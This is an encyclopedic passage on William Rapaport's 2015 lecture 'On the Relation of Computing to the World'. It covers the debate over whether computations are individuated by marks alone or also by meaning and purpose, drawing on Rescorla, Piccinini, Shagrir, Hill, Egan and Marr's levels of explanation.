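# William Rapaport's lecture "On the Relation of Computing to the World"

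## The lecture, its question and the theory behind it

*On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015) is a lecture in the philosophy of computer science by William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. A computer works by rearranging marks, or electrical states that serve as marks, according to fixed rules. People use computers to calculate wages, play chess or steer a robot arm. Rapaport asks whether a complete description of a computation can cover only the marks, or whether it must also mention what the marks stand for and the job the computation does.

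Rapaport gave the lecture as winner of the 2015 Covey Award of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). According to IACAP's *Covey Award 2015* (2015), he gave it at CEPE-IACAP 2015, a joint conference at the University of Delaware from 22 to 25 June. He dated a draft 21 April 2015 and a revised version 22 August. Springer published the text in 2017 as a chapter (pages 29 to 64) of *Philosophy and Computing*, a volume of papers from the conference edited by Thomas Powers. Rapaport returned to the theme in his 2023 textbook, *Philosophy of Computer Science*, and adapted parts of the lecture for chapter 16, "Programs and the World".

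Rapaport taught a course on the philosophy of computer science at Buffalo from 2004 to 2010, and he noticed the lecture's theme while turning his course notes into the textbook. He thinks that raising questions matters more in a philosophy textbook than answering them, and he took the same approach in the lecture: "I only promise to raise questions, not to answer them". He told his audience that he had not yet committed himself to a position, and in his conclusion he was still struggling with the issues. The lecture offers no proof, though he leans one way at several points. He took firmer positions later. Three years after the lecture, *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (Rapaport, 2018) flatly described computers as purely syntactic devices.

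### The question

Rapaport asks what someone did when they pressed 2, +, 3 and = on a pocket calculator and read 5 on the display. He offers three answers: they pressed certain buttons in a certain order, they added two numbers, or they added two numbers by pressing those buttons. All three are correct in some sense. The first describes only a finger and the device, but adding involves numbers, which are not among the buttons. The third answer also requires an explanation of why pressing those buttons amounts to adding. According to Rapaport, that explanation seems to need an interpretation of the marks.

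The same choice arises for what happens inside the calculator. A narrow description of a computation mentions only what happens inside the system, such as printing and erasing marks. A wide description mentions what the symbols stand for, or what the computation is for, in the outside world. Rapaport grants that computing might be both narrow and wide, in which case one has to explain how the two descriptions fit together. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends the narrow description, holding that one can tell computations apart without mentioning what their symbols mean, while Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's, argues that an algorithm has to include its purpose.

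Rapaport treats several pairs of terms as names for one contrast: internal and external, narrow and wide, syntactic and semantic, local and global, intrinsic and extrinsic. He adds "indigenous" and "inherited", the philosopher Michael Rescorla's terms for meaning that belongs to a system itself and meaning that others assign to it.

These pairs do not always coincide, though it is convenient to treat them as one. Something external need not be physical. The numbers in the calculator case are external to the marks on the display, but they are not physical objects. Meaning need not be external either. Rapaport's own theory is about a kind of meaning that consists of relations inside a system, so it falls on the semantic side of one pair and the internal side of another. In his conclusion, he distinguishes external from internal semantics and says that both exist.

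The word "internal" is also somewhat imprecise. When Rapaport first states his question, he contrasts computing that is about the world with computing that is about descriptions of the world. A description of the world has a subject matter, which a stroke on a tape need not have. Someone could therefore agree that a computer deals only with descriptions and still insist that any full account of the computation include what those descriptions are about. Calling that view "internal" would obscure the second claim.

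### Turing machines and algorithms

The standard model for a narrow description is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It is an abstract device that follows fixed rules to move along a tape and to read and write on it. Each cell of the tape holds a mark or a blank.

Such a description does not have to mention numbers. Suppose the tape holds three strokes, then a blank, then two more strokes. Following its rules, the machine moves right to the blank, prints a stroke there, continues to the end of the row and erases the last stroke, leaving five strokes. If a user lets a row of *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine has added 3 and 2.

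Turing designed his machines to simulate people who calculated by hand, and Rapaport points out that Turing did not discuss the people who would use them. All the data are on the tape before the machine starts, and when it halts, the result is left on the tape for anyone who can interpret it. Rapaport says the tape looks like both the machine's memory and its channel to the outside, and which of these we take it to be matters for his question. If the tape is only memory, the stroke-by-stroke account is the only accurate description of what the machine does. If it is a channel to a user, that account is still accurate, but one may also describe what the strokes mean.

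Turing's model makes exact the informal notion of an algorithm. Rapaport condenses several older characterisations, including those of Donald Knuth and A. A. Markov, into a definition of his own. An algorithm, for an executor E [to accomplish a goal G], is a procedure P that meets these conditions:

- P is a finite set or sequence of statements, each of which consists of finitely many marks from a finite alphabet.
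- Each statement is unambiguous for E. That is, E "knows how" to carry it out, is able to do so, can do so in a finite time, and afterwards "knows" what to do next.
- P halts after a finite time.
- [P ends with G accomplished.]

The executor may be a person or a processor. "Knowing how" means only being able in principle to carry out the statement, and "knowing" what comes next means only that there is a deterministic way to get from one statement to another. The rules for the stroke machine satisfy everything outside the square brackets, whether or not anybody has thought of numbers. Rapaport deliberately leaves open whether the bracketed words are essential. He also leaves open, in the first condition, whether the letters of a program carry meaning. He first writes that the statements consist of symbols, then corrects this to "uninterpreted marks", and he notes that the issue is another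 form of his question.

The brackets mark a shift in emphasis. Three years earlier, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, Rapaport had described an algorithm as a procedure for an executor to achieve a goal, with no brackets around the goal. He did allow that the requirement could be relaxed, and gave the example of a procedure for computing 2+2 and then reading *Moby Dick*.

### Syntax and semantics in the broad senses

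Most people use "syntax" for the grammar of a language and "semantics" for the meanings of its words. Rapaport uses both terms far more broadly, and much of his argument depends on these broader senses. He starts from the philosopher Charles Morris's 1938 definitions of semantics as the study of the relations of signs to the objects they apply to, and of "syntactics" as the study of the formal relations of signs to one another. Rapaport drops the restriction to signs. For him, syntax consists of the properties of the members of a single domain and the relations among them, whether or not that domain is a language. Semantics consists of the relations between two domains, one of which is used to understand the other.

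A French-English dictionary, for example, relates one set of words to another, so it belongs to semantics. An English dictionary relates words within a single set, so Rapaport counts it as syntax, although most people would say that it gives meanings. He also counts truth tables in logic as syntax, because they pair strings of marks with the letters T and F, which are marks too.

By these definitions, the structure of the world is also syntax, because it consists of properties and relations within a single domain. In the domain of numbers, 5 is prime, is greater than 3, and is the sum of 2 and 3. Cups on a table likewise have shapes and stand beside one another. Philosophers call the inventory and structure of a domain its ontology, and Rapaport concludes in a footnote that ontology is syntax, by his definition of syntax. Two domains can therefore stand in a semantic relation while each has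 its own syntax, and a domain is called semantic because of its role in that relation, not because of the kind of thing it is. It does not follow that the world resembles a language or that cups are symbols. The world is the semantic domain when people use it to understand sentences, but sentences take that role when people read about a place they have never visited.

When Rapaport claims that syntax can be enough for meaning, he uses "syntax" broadly, to cover every relation inside the system, including relations between its words and its stored perceptions. Someone who takes "syntax" to mean only grammar or the shapes of characters will think the claim is bolder than it is.

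### The Chinese Room and syntactic semantics

John Searle, an earlier winner of the Covey Award, had argued in 1980 that syntax is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in a language he does know. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, and the rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker. The room thus passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Yet the man still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program for Chinese would likewise only handle symbols by their shapes. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

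Rapaport replied with his theory of syntactic semantics, which he developed in papers including those from 1988, 1995 and 2012. The theory is that meaning can consist of relations among symbols inside one system, so syntax can be enough for understanding. The 2012 paper sets out the theory as three principles.

Internalism is the principle that a thinking agent has direct access only to internal representatives of outside objects. Rapaport argues for it from perception. When someone looks at a pink ice cube, light from the cube sets off signals in the eye and then in the brain, and the experience follows after a short delay. The two eyes also deliver slightly different images of the cube, and a person can notice both. Rapaport infers from this that the person does not perceive the cube itself. A critic can accept the physiology and reject the inference, because the events in the brain may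 be how a person sees the cube rather than what the person sees.

Syntacticism is the principle that words, their meanings and the relations between them are all syntactic. Rapaport derives it from internalism, the view that meanings are in the mind. Nothing outside the mind corresponds to the word "unicorn", so its meaning must be internal, and he prefers to treat "horse" the same way. If words and meanings are both in the mind, and their two domains are merged into one, the relations between them hold within a single domain, which makes them syntactic by definition.

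Recursive understanding is the principle that people understand one thing in terms of another that they already understand. This chain cannot go back forever, and according to Rapaport it ends in a domain that they understand in terms of itself, by getting used to how its parts relate to one another.

Rapaport did not deny that computers and people have causal links to their surroundings. In a passage of the 1988 paper that he quotes thirty years later, he allows that a computer may have perceptual links to the outside world but does not think it needs them to understand language, since the system has no access to them. By 2012 he was arguing that syntax suffices for semantic cognition, so cognition is computable and computers are capable of thinking. The 2012 paper was a reply to the philosopher James Fetzer, who denied every part of this. Fetzer objected that the marks a computer manipulates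 may affect its behaviour but do not stand for anything *for the computer*. Rapaport answered that Fetzer had at most described present machines and would need to show that the marks could not come to stand for something.

Rapaport's favourite case, from a 2006 paper, is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water ran over the other, and Keller grasped that the word meant the water. In Rapaport's account, the word and the water each reached her mind as a set of neural firings, and one set came to serve as the meaning of the other. The theory therefore requires representations of what a word means as well as of the word itself. Searle's man in the room seems worse off than Keller. He has Chinese characters and a rule book, but unless the rules bring in something that can serve as the characters' meanings, he has no equivalent of Keller's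 representations of water.

The lecture returns to the Chinese Room only briefly. Rapaport asks whether Searle's man was told "Follow the rule book!" or "To understand Chinese, follow the rule book!" He supposes that Searle meant the first. In that case, the man in the room can truthfully say that he does not know what he is doing beyond following rules. According to Rapaport, a Chinese speaker outside can just as truthfully tell him that he is understanding Chinese. The man resembles Molière's bourgeois gentleman, who had been speaking prose for forty years without knowing it.

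Searle would reject the outside observer's conclusion that the man understands Chinese, and the passage contains no independent argument for it. The conclusion also fits awkwardly with Rapaport's older theory. Rapaport (2000), in *Syntactic Semantics*, held that the internal, first-person point of view makes the external one superfluous for understanding cognition, but in the lecture he relies on the external point of view to attribute an understanding of Chinese to the man. He could reply with his 2012 suggestion that minds are virtual machines running on brains or computers. On that view, the internal point of view that matters would belong to the running program, not the man who executes it. In the lecture, he only cites earlier papers on this point in a footnote.

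## When do two machines perform the same computation?

Philosophers use "individuation" to mean deciding whether two machines or descriptions count as the same computation. The answer can depend on whether the description is narrow or wide, even for a very simple machine.

### One row of strokes, three functions

Rapaport takes such a machine from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. It copies the row of strokes on its tape and appends the copy to the original, so one stroke becomes two and two become four. This looks like doubling a number, but that depends on which rows of strokes stand for which numbers, and textbooks differ. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, lists three popular conventions. Suppose that a user wants to give the machine the number 3:

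| Convention | Strokes put in for 3 | Strokes left on the tape | Number read off | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* strokes stand for *n* | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2*n* |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* | 4 | 8 | 7 | 2*n* + 1 |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* as input, *n* strokes as output | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2*n* + 2 |

Under the second convention, the user enters the number *n* as *n* + 1 strokes. The machine turns these into 2*n* + 2 strokes, which stand for 2*n* + 1. Under the third convention, the machine starts and ends with the same numbers of strokes as before, but the user counts every final stroke and gets 2*n* + 2. The machine's run is therefore the same in the last two rows of the table.

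The third convention uses different codes for input and output, which Rapaport points out is common, even though it may seem perverse. For example, some translation programs turn a Chinese sentence into an internal representation of its meaning and then produce an English sentence from that representation.

Rescorla concludes that the statement "this machine computes that function" is incomplete when the function is numerical. A machine computes a numerical function only relative to a correlation between strings and numbers. People overlook the correlation because they usually hold it fixed.

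### Which machine is it, and what does it do?

Rapaport separates two questions. "Which Turing machine is this?" has one answer, which the machine's instructions determine. "What does this Turing machine do?" has one syntactic answer, plus one for each interpretation. With Rescorla's three conventions, that makes four answers. The syntactic one is that the machine appends a copy of its input, and the other three are that it computes 2*n*, 2*n* + 1 or 2*n* + 2.

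Rapaport thinks the syntactic answer is the most neutral. Someone who found the machine in a desert, with no users around, could reasonably say that it appends copies. But explaining why anyone would want such a machine would probably require interpreting the strokes.

The syntactic answer to the second question does not answer the first. Two machines with different instruction tables are different Turing machines, but they can do the same thing to strings. For example, both can append a copy of their input, perhaps by moving along the tape in different orders.

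Piccinini (2004), in *Computation Without Representation*, defends a theory of individuation on the narrow side of this distinction. He rejects what he calls the received view, that a computational state's content is part of what makes it the state it is. He proposes to tell states apart by their functional properties, meaning what they do within the mechanism. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Piccinini observes that computability theorists typically distinguish symbols by their geometrical shape. A string may have several interpretations or none, and the mechanism's identity does not depend on them.

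In his 2008 paper *Computers*, Piccinini applies the same approach to kinds of computer. He classifies them as analog or digital, and as hard-wired or programmable, by their mechanistic properties. He holds that these properties also determine which functions a system can compute. That claim is plausible for functions from strings to strings, but Rescorla's conventions show that mechanistic properties aren't enough to determine which functions of numbers a system can compute.

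Rapaport likes an analogy from the same paper. A loom set up to weave a certain pattern will weave it from any kind of thread. Puce, purple and plum threads will still produce the pattern of an American flag, but a customer who wants an actual flag needs red, white and blue ones. Rapaport treats the pattern as internal to the program and the colours as external. He doubts it makes sense to ask which is more important, because that depends on what the user wants.

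The loom shows how a process can ignore some features of its input, but the analogy is imperfect because colour is a physical property of the thread, while the number that a row of strokes stands for is not a physical property of the row. Piccinini's opponents need not claim that meanings affect how the machine runs. In another passage in the lecture, Rescorla himself writes that inherited meanings make no difference to a machine's syntactic operations. The two sides can agree about everything that happens inside the machine and still disagree about whether two runs count as the same computation.

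### The divisor program

Rescorla's counterexample is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. If the second number is zero, the program returns the first. Otherwise, it replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second, then repeats the process. Given 115 and 20, it goes to 20 and 15, then 15 and 5, then 5 and 0, and returns 5.

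In a hypothetical society that counts in base 13, the numeral "115" stands for 187 (169 + 13 + 5) and "20" stands for 26. The correct sequence for these numbers is 187 and 26, then 26 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 1 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 1. A machine that handles numerals exactly as the first machine does will still print "5", which is wrong. The error occurs at the first division, where the remainder should be 5 but the machine writes "15", which stands for 18 in base 13.

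In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla stipulates that the two machines have the same local, intrinsic physical properties and differ only in their users. One machine follows the instruction to calculate a remainder and the other does not, so in Rescorla's view only the first carries out the program. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), Rescorla concludes more generally that relations to the social environment sometimes help determine whether a physical system realises a computation.

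Rescorla rejects the objection that the program is really about numerals and that talk of numbers is shorthand. He replies that "add 1" and "replace this decimal numeral with the next decimal numeral" are different instructions, because only the second mentions a particular notation. Computer scientists routinely write instructions of the first sort. An early published design for a register machine, an idealised computer with numbered storage places, includes the instruction to add 1 to the number in a given register. Rescorla thinks that treating all such instructions as being about numerals would revise computer science, and that we would need an excellent argument for doing so.

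Piccinini and Rescorla both appeal to the practice of computer science but reach opposite conclusions. Both can cite real examples, since Turing machines operate on marks, while textbooks often specify register machines in terms of numbers. This suggests that practice alone will not produce one rule for every computation, and Rescorla does not propose one. He rejects the view that all computation involves representation, and gives the example of a lift controller with four buttons and four states (door open or closed, on the first or second floor). An ordinary lift can implement this model without any of its states representing anything.

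The lift also complicates the contrast between narrow and wide. According to Rescorla, a physical system implements the model only if it can travel between floors and has a door that opens and closes. A box of circuits with the same pattern of internal changes would not qualify. A description of a computation can therefore mention floors and doors without treating anything as a symbol.

### Rapaport's reply to the divisor case

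Rapaport, who credits the idea to his colleague Stuart Shapiro, considers the same program in Common Lisp. In that language, the setting `*read-base*` determines how the computer interprets the numerals a user types, and `*print-base*` determines how it displays numbers. With `*read-base*` at its default of 10, the computer reads "115" as one hundred and fifteen and might store it in binary as 1110011. With the setting at 13, it reads "115" as 187, or 10111011 in binary. The same code then works on the binary forms and gives 5 in one case and 1 in the other. Rapaport concludes that both machines correctly execute the same algorithm, although their different settings make them physically different inside.

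This changes the example, because Rescorla stipulated that the machines are physical duplicates, and a different stored setting is a physical difference. If the base-13 society has a machine with `*read-base*` still at 10, the counterexample still works. Rapaport has shown that people who count in base 13 could have a machine that runs the same code and suits them, but not that Rescorla's duplicate is such a machine.

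The reply does help locate the problem, because the procedure for finding divisors can be the same in both cases, with only the conversion between numerals and internal states differing. A defender of the narrow view might then say that the duplicate correctly found the divisor of 115 and 20, and that its users misread both the question and the answer. But this already treats the internal states as standing for 115 and 20. Rapaport mentions that one could instead say the algorithm works on binary numerals. Rescorla can then repeat his objection, since an instruction about binary numerals is still not an instruction about numbers.

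Elsewhere in the lecture, Rapaport does not choose between the narrow and wide views. On the narrow view, there is one algorithm and it works correctly, but only people who count in base 10 can use it to find divisors. On the wide view, the program does something wrong when users give it base-13 numerals.

### Input and output

The two divisor machines cause a problem only when someone supplies numerals and reads the result. Rapaport therefore asks whether inputs and outputs are essential to an algorithm. He admits that denying this may seem outrageous, since a mathematical function is a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs. Yet Knuth defines an algorithm as having "zero or more inputs", whereas Markov required some initial objects, which could vary within known limits.

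Rapaport suggests that a program that prints the prime numbers one after another has an implicit input, although it seems to need none. His reason is that it produces the first prime, then the second, and so on, without a user choosing which prime to print. A constant function, which always gives the same result, can likewise take anything as its implicit input.

Outputs raise a similar problem. Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir suggested that a machine's output might be unreadable, and Rapaport imagines a computer whose printer has run out of ink, or whose programmer forgot to include a print command. He also gives a three-line procedure that doubles a number, adds one and stores the result without displaying it. The two divisor machines would seem to do the same thing if "output" means only the final internal result, but they differ if it means something that a user reads and interprets.

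Rapaport himself suggests that algorithms might not need inputs and outputs when we conceive of them narrowly, but they do when we conceive of them widely. A user has to encode outside information in a form the machine can handle, and someone or something has to decode the result. Rapaport adds that the encoding and decoding must themselves be algorithmic.

Rescorla shows why this requirement matters with an example. It uses a set of numbers with infinitely many members and infinitely many non-members. Rows with an even number of strokes stand for the members, in order, and rows with an odd number stand for the non-members. Under this code, a machine can report whether a number belongs to the set by checking whether its row is even or odd. This works even for the set of numbers that encode the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms are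 consistent, no algorithm can decide membership in that set under an ordinary notation. The machine's task is trivial only because the code already separates members from non-members. Rescorla argues that we must therefore require the code to be computable, which makes it circular to define computable numerical functions by appeal to Turing machines.

### A gate that is AND or OR

The cases so far allow a compromise in which interpretation matters for a machine's inputs and outputs, and a narrow description covers everything in between. Shagrir, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that we also need meaning to settle what happens in between. The lecture does not discuss this argument, although Shagrir had published a version of it in 2001 and Rapaport cites him on other points. Shagrir's *In Defense of the Semantic View of Computation* (2020) defines the semantic view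 as the claim that semantic properties play an essential role in individuating physical computing systems. His main argument is that one physical system can implement several formal structures at the same time, even through the same physical properties.

*Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) begins with an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. An electrical gate has two inputs, each at 0 or 5 volts, and outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5. If 5 volts counts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, it outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an OR gate.

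In 2020 Piccinini replied to cases of relabelling that swapping labels changes nothing about the device. Shagrir's own example is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve swapping labels. His gate distinguishes low voltages (0 to 2.5), middle voltages (2.5 to 5) and high voltages (5 to 10). It outputs high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle in every other case. Suppose that high always counts as 1 and low always counts as 0. The gate then computes AND if the middle range counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1.

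Shagrir pairs this gate with another that distinguishes the same three ranges. When the middle range counts as 0, the second gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and the pair can add two binary digits. The first gate outputs the carried digit and the second outputs the units digit. When the middle range counts as 1, both gates compute OR and the pair no longer adds.

Shagrir's example challenges Rapaport's claim that "Which Turing machine is this?" has only one answer. The answer is unique for an abstract Turing machine because its alphabet is part of its definition. For a physical device, someone first has to decide which voltages count as the same mark, and the example allows more than one decision. So even a purely syntactic description of a device may depend on a choice that its physical structure does not settle.

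Shagrir thinks we identify which computation a system performs by looking at its task, which gives its states their content. His thesis in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), which he calls "content impact", is that computational theories of cognition make essential reference to some features of content. He defends a more ambitious theory in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), arguing that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties, which stomachs and hurricanes lack. In his account, a computing system implements some formal structure, represents things in a target domain and preserves certain relations among those things.

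### Individuation without content

Dewhurst accepts that we cannot tell whether a gate computes AND or OR until we assign content to its states, but he denies that this matters for individuating computations. The full table of voltages already distinguishes Sprevak's gate from its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0. For Shagrir's device, the table with all three ranges describes everything the mechanism does, and the two-valued tables only simplify it. In Dewhurst's view, AND and OR are logical interpretations of a computation we have already identified.

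Dewhurst acknowledges a problem with this position. If people also used a second pair of gates for adding, and those gates distinguished only two voltage ranges, most people would say that the pair performs the same computation as Shagrir's adder. Dewhurst has to say that the computations differ, though the two devices can carry out the same mathematical operation. Taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, since no two are exactly alike. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences are relevant, or that one could accept the result, but he is unsure which response is best.

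In the lecture, Rapaport wants to be able to say that the algorithm stays the same across different users or settings. Accepting the result would make individuation nearly useless for that purpose. Relying on experts is more promising, but then the physical structure no longer determines the computation by itself.

Piccinini gives up less, according to Dewhurst. He concedes that Shagrir's device implements several computations at once and holds that the context determines which explains the most. This brings him fairly close to Shagrir, though they still disagree about whether the relevant facts about context must be facts about meaning. In August 2015, two months after Rapaport's lecture, Piccinini argued in *Does Computation Require Representation?* that one can define almost any paradigm case of a computing system without positing representations.

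The dispute is still open. In a recent paper, *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir objects that the philosopher Frances Egan, who takes computational theories to specify mathematical functions, has yet to explain how she would handle such indeterminate devices. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan considers a device whose inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of a surface and whose output represents pressure on both. She agrees that these contents would account for interpreting the device as computing AND. But she argues that the outside facts that determine how it behaves are causal, because they concern which voltages reach it, and its response to those voltages depends on its internal organisation.

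Egan's answer works best when different surroundings send different voltages to the device. It is less clear how the answer would help with Rescorla's divisor machines, which receive the same numerals and respond in the same way. The only relevant difference between those machines is which numbers their users take the numerals to stand for.

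## Does an algorithm include its purpose?

Rapaport's definition of an algorithm puts the goal in square brackets. If the goal is optional, the basic form of an algorithm is "Do P", where P is the procedure. If it is essential, the form is "To accomplish goal G, do P". Rapaport treats the short form as narrow and the long one as wide, because a purpose clause usually mentions something outside the machine, such as a game of chess or a sauce.

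### Hill's argument for including the purpose

Robin Hill's *What an Algorithm Is*, which Rapaport discussed before it appeared in print in 2016, starts from how computer scientists name, teach and exchange algorithms rather than from Turing machines. Hill first defines an algorithm as a finite, abstract and effective structure of steps, given as commands. "Abstract" means that the algorithm exists apart from any particular copy or run of it. "Effective" means that following the steps takes no judgement or insight.

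Hill then finds this definition too thin. One of her examples is Rot13, which replaces each letter of a text with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Those instructions leave out both the purpose, which is to disguise the text, and Rot13's most interesting feature. Because the English alphabet has 26 letters, applying the same steps a second time restores the original, so decoding needs no separate procedure. Another example is binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list and works only if the list is already sorted.

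Hill counts an algorithm's purpose as part of the algorithm, so she adds that it must be "accomplishing a given purpose under given provisions". She says that almost everyone who learns or chooses an algorithm gets some understanding of the task along with the instructions.

The addition rules out some things that a Turing machine can do, such as reading a number, changing it, changing it back and writing it out again. Hill says this is not an algorithm, because it accomplishes no task. But she allows that even printing a single zero could qualify if we told a story in which somebody wanted that result. So whether a procedure is an algorithm can depend on whether anyone has a use for it.

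### Following instructions blindly

Rapaport begins his argument for the other side with an experience from 1992, when he was about to teach a spreadsheet program he had never used in a course for students who were afraid of computers. His teaching assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells, then type an equals sign in a third cell and click on the first two. That version did not require a plus sign, so nothing he typed looked like addition, and he followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding. When she told him, his first reaction was to ask why she had not said so before they began.

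Knowing the purpose helped Rapaport understand what he was doing, but the spreadsheet produced the sum without it. He connects this with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called Turing's "strange inversion of reasoning". Before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. According to Dennett, Turing realised that one could "squeeze out the last tiny smidgens of understanding" from their tasks and leave only mechanical actions. Rapaport concludes that algorithms can have purposes but do not have to.

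The argument shows that whoever carries out P need not know G. Hill can accept this, since her definition requires steps that take no understanding. Her claim is about what an algorithm is, and people can carry out instructions without knowing everything about them. Rapaport also grants that a person who wants to add with the machine needs something like a user manual that gives the purpose and explains how to read the inputs and outputs. Better evidence for leaving G out is that the procedure and the goal can vary independently.

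### Chess, war and hollandaise sauce

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, taking up a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined one computer that plays chess and another that simulates the Six Day War of 1967, both going through the same internal steps. If an algorithm has the form "Do P", the computers run one algorithm with two uses. If it has the form "To accomplish G, do P", they run two algorithms, because the goals differ. Rapaport mentions a less fanciful case, a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

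It can be useful to count the two programs as different algorithms or as the same one. Someone shopping for a chess program will not be satisfied with a war simulator, no matter how similar their steps are. But a programmer who finds a mistake in the procedure they share has only one procedure to correct.

It is unclear whether Hill would count the same steps used for two purposes as one algorithm or two. She notes that one algorithm can accomplish more than one task. Sorting a list by a value, for example, also groups the entries that share that value, and a user may want only the grouping. Here she seems to have a single algorithm in mind. But her final definition refers to "a given purpose", and read strictly, it would make sorting and grouping two algorithms with identical steps.

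In Fodor's case, one procedure serves two goals. The philosopher Carol Cleland uses a recipe for hollandaise sauce to show that someone can also follow a procedure without achieving its goal. In Rapaport's version, the cook mixes eggs and oil, which on Earth form an emulsion that is the sauce. Suppose that on the Moon they form only a messy mixture. A recipe of the form "Do P" still works there, because the cook has carried out every step, but a recipe of the form "To make hollandaise sauce, do P" fails.

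Rapaport briefly suggests another description, in which the recipe's output is an abstract type of hollandaise and the lunar goop is one instance of it. This description is hard to accept, because by the same reasoning anything left in the bowl would be an instance of hollandaise.

The recipe is not an algorithm by Hill's definition. Recipes call for judgement, and she holds that a set of instructions is not an algorithm if people can follow it well or badly. Cleland does count recipes as algorithms.

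Even if someone wrote the recipe so exactly that it left nothing to the cook's judgement, Hill could appeal to her phrase "under given provisions". Conditions on Earth would be one of the provisions, so the lunar cook would have misapplied a correct algorithm. She could say the same of the base-13 users of the divisor program, with base-10 numerals as the provision. Hill does hold that when an algorithm fails in execution, the fault lies with the implementation or the application. A drawback is that an algorithm can then never be wrong. In her view, an algorithm for a task must perform that task, so a faulty attempt at a sorting algorithm is not a sorting algorithm.

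### What is Marr's top level about?

A similar dispute arose in the study of vision. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The "computational" level describes what the system does, the algorithmic level how it does it, and the physical level how brain tissue or hardware carries it out. Rapaport dislikes these names and prefers "functional", "computational" and "implementational". He also finds the first level unclear, because people disagree about whether it includes a purpose.

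Frances Egan takes the top level to be the mathematical function that the system computes. In Marr's theory, for example, an early stage of vision computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, an operation that smooths an image and helps locate sharp changes in brightness. Egan argued in *Computation and Content* (1995) that this mathematical description is what identifies the computation. Her main reason is that the description does not depend on the system's surroundings. An identical mechanism in a different environment, or in an organ of hearing, would compute the same function, but its states would not represent the edges of visible objects.

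Content still has a role in Egan's account. A theory of vision has to explain how a creature sees, and a mathematical function alone does not explain this. The theorist describes the states as representing edges to show how computing the function helps the creature see in its normal surroundings. In later work, including *Computational Models: A Modest Role for Content* (2010), Egan treats such descriptions as a gloss on the theory and not as part of what makes the computation the one it is.

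Barton Anderson, who studies vision, reads Marr's top level as the goal or task that the computation serves. This reading fits the philosopher John Bickle's account, in which Marr was reacting against researchers who described what neurons did without asking what the activity was for.

Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel suggest that the top level combines two separate questions: what function the system computes, which is Egan's concern, and why that function suits the system's environment, which is closer to Anderson's. In the vision example, the function suits the environment because sharp changes in brightness often mark the boundaries of objects. This is a fact about light and surfaces, so mathematics alone could not establish it.

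### Rapaport's four levels

Rapaport adopts this division and combines it with Hill's purpose clause. He splits Marr's top level in two, giving four levels. In his formulas, *G* is the task, described in the language of the outside world, and *f* is a function from an input *i* to an output *o*. `A_f` is an algorithm with the same input-output behaviour as *f*, and `I_A_f` is an implementation of that algorithm, perhaps in a brain or a computer.

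The example in the table does not come from the lecture. In it, someone wants to cover a floor of 115 by 20 units with square tiles, all the same size and as large as possible, without cutting any.

| Level | Formula | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Computational"-what | `Do f(i) = o` | Find the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, which is 5 |
| "Computational"-why | `To G, do f(i) = o` | To find the largest tile that exactly covers the floor, find the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20 |
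| Algorithmic | `To G, do A_f(i) = o` | To find that tile, apply Euclid's steps to 115 and 20 |
| Implementation | `To G, do I_A_f(i) = o` | To find that tile, run Euclid's steps on a particular machine |

Euclid's steps are the repeated divisions of the divisor program. Rapaport observes that once we identify the goal, we can reinterpret the procedure in the goal's terms. Here each remainder becomes a strip of uncovered floor. Five squares with sides of 20 fit along the floor and leave a strip of 20 by 15. One square with sides of 15 fits into that strip and leaves 15 by 5. Three squares with sides of 5 fill the rest exactly. The tile therefore has sides of 5, and covering the floor takes 92 tiles (23 rows of 4).

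Rapaport notes that the task and the method can vary independently. A pupil who wants to reduce the fraction 20/115 to 4/23 can use the same function and steps as the tiler. The tiler could replace Euclid's steps with a cruder algorithm that tries every whole number from 20 downwards until one divides both sides.

The purpose clause appears in three of the four formulas, including the one for the algorithm. The scheme describes a computation that someone is already using for a task, so the clause does not support Hill's view that the task is part of the algorithm. A machine could still carry out the instructions if "To G" were deleted from the last two formulas.

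In a footnote, Rapaport reports a complication that Egan raised in 1995, citing the philosopher Colin McGinn. Even a purely mathematical description can begin with a purpose, as in "To compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, do the following". In the tile example, one could write "To find the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, apply Euclid's steps". This states a goal without mentioning floors, so a description can include a purpose without being wide in the sense of referring to physical surroundings. Hill's examples include both kinds of purpose. She describes the purpose of a sorting algorithm as producing a sorted list from an unsorted one, and that of Eliza, an early chatbot, as simulating sympathetic human conversation.

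This leaves room for a middle position, in which Euclid's algorithm is essentially a way to find common divisors but has no essential connection to tiles.

### Can a program be wrong if it has no purpose?

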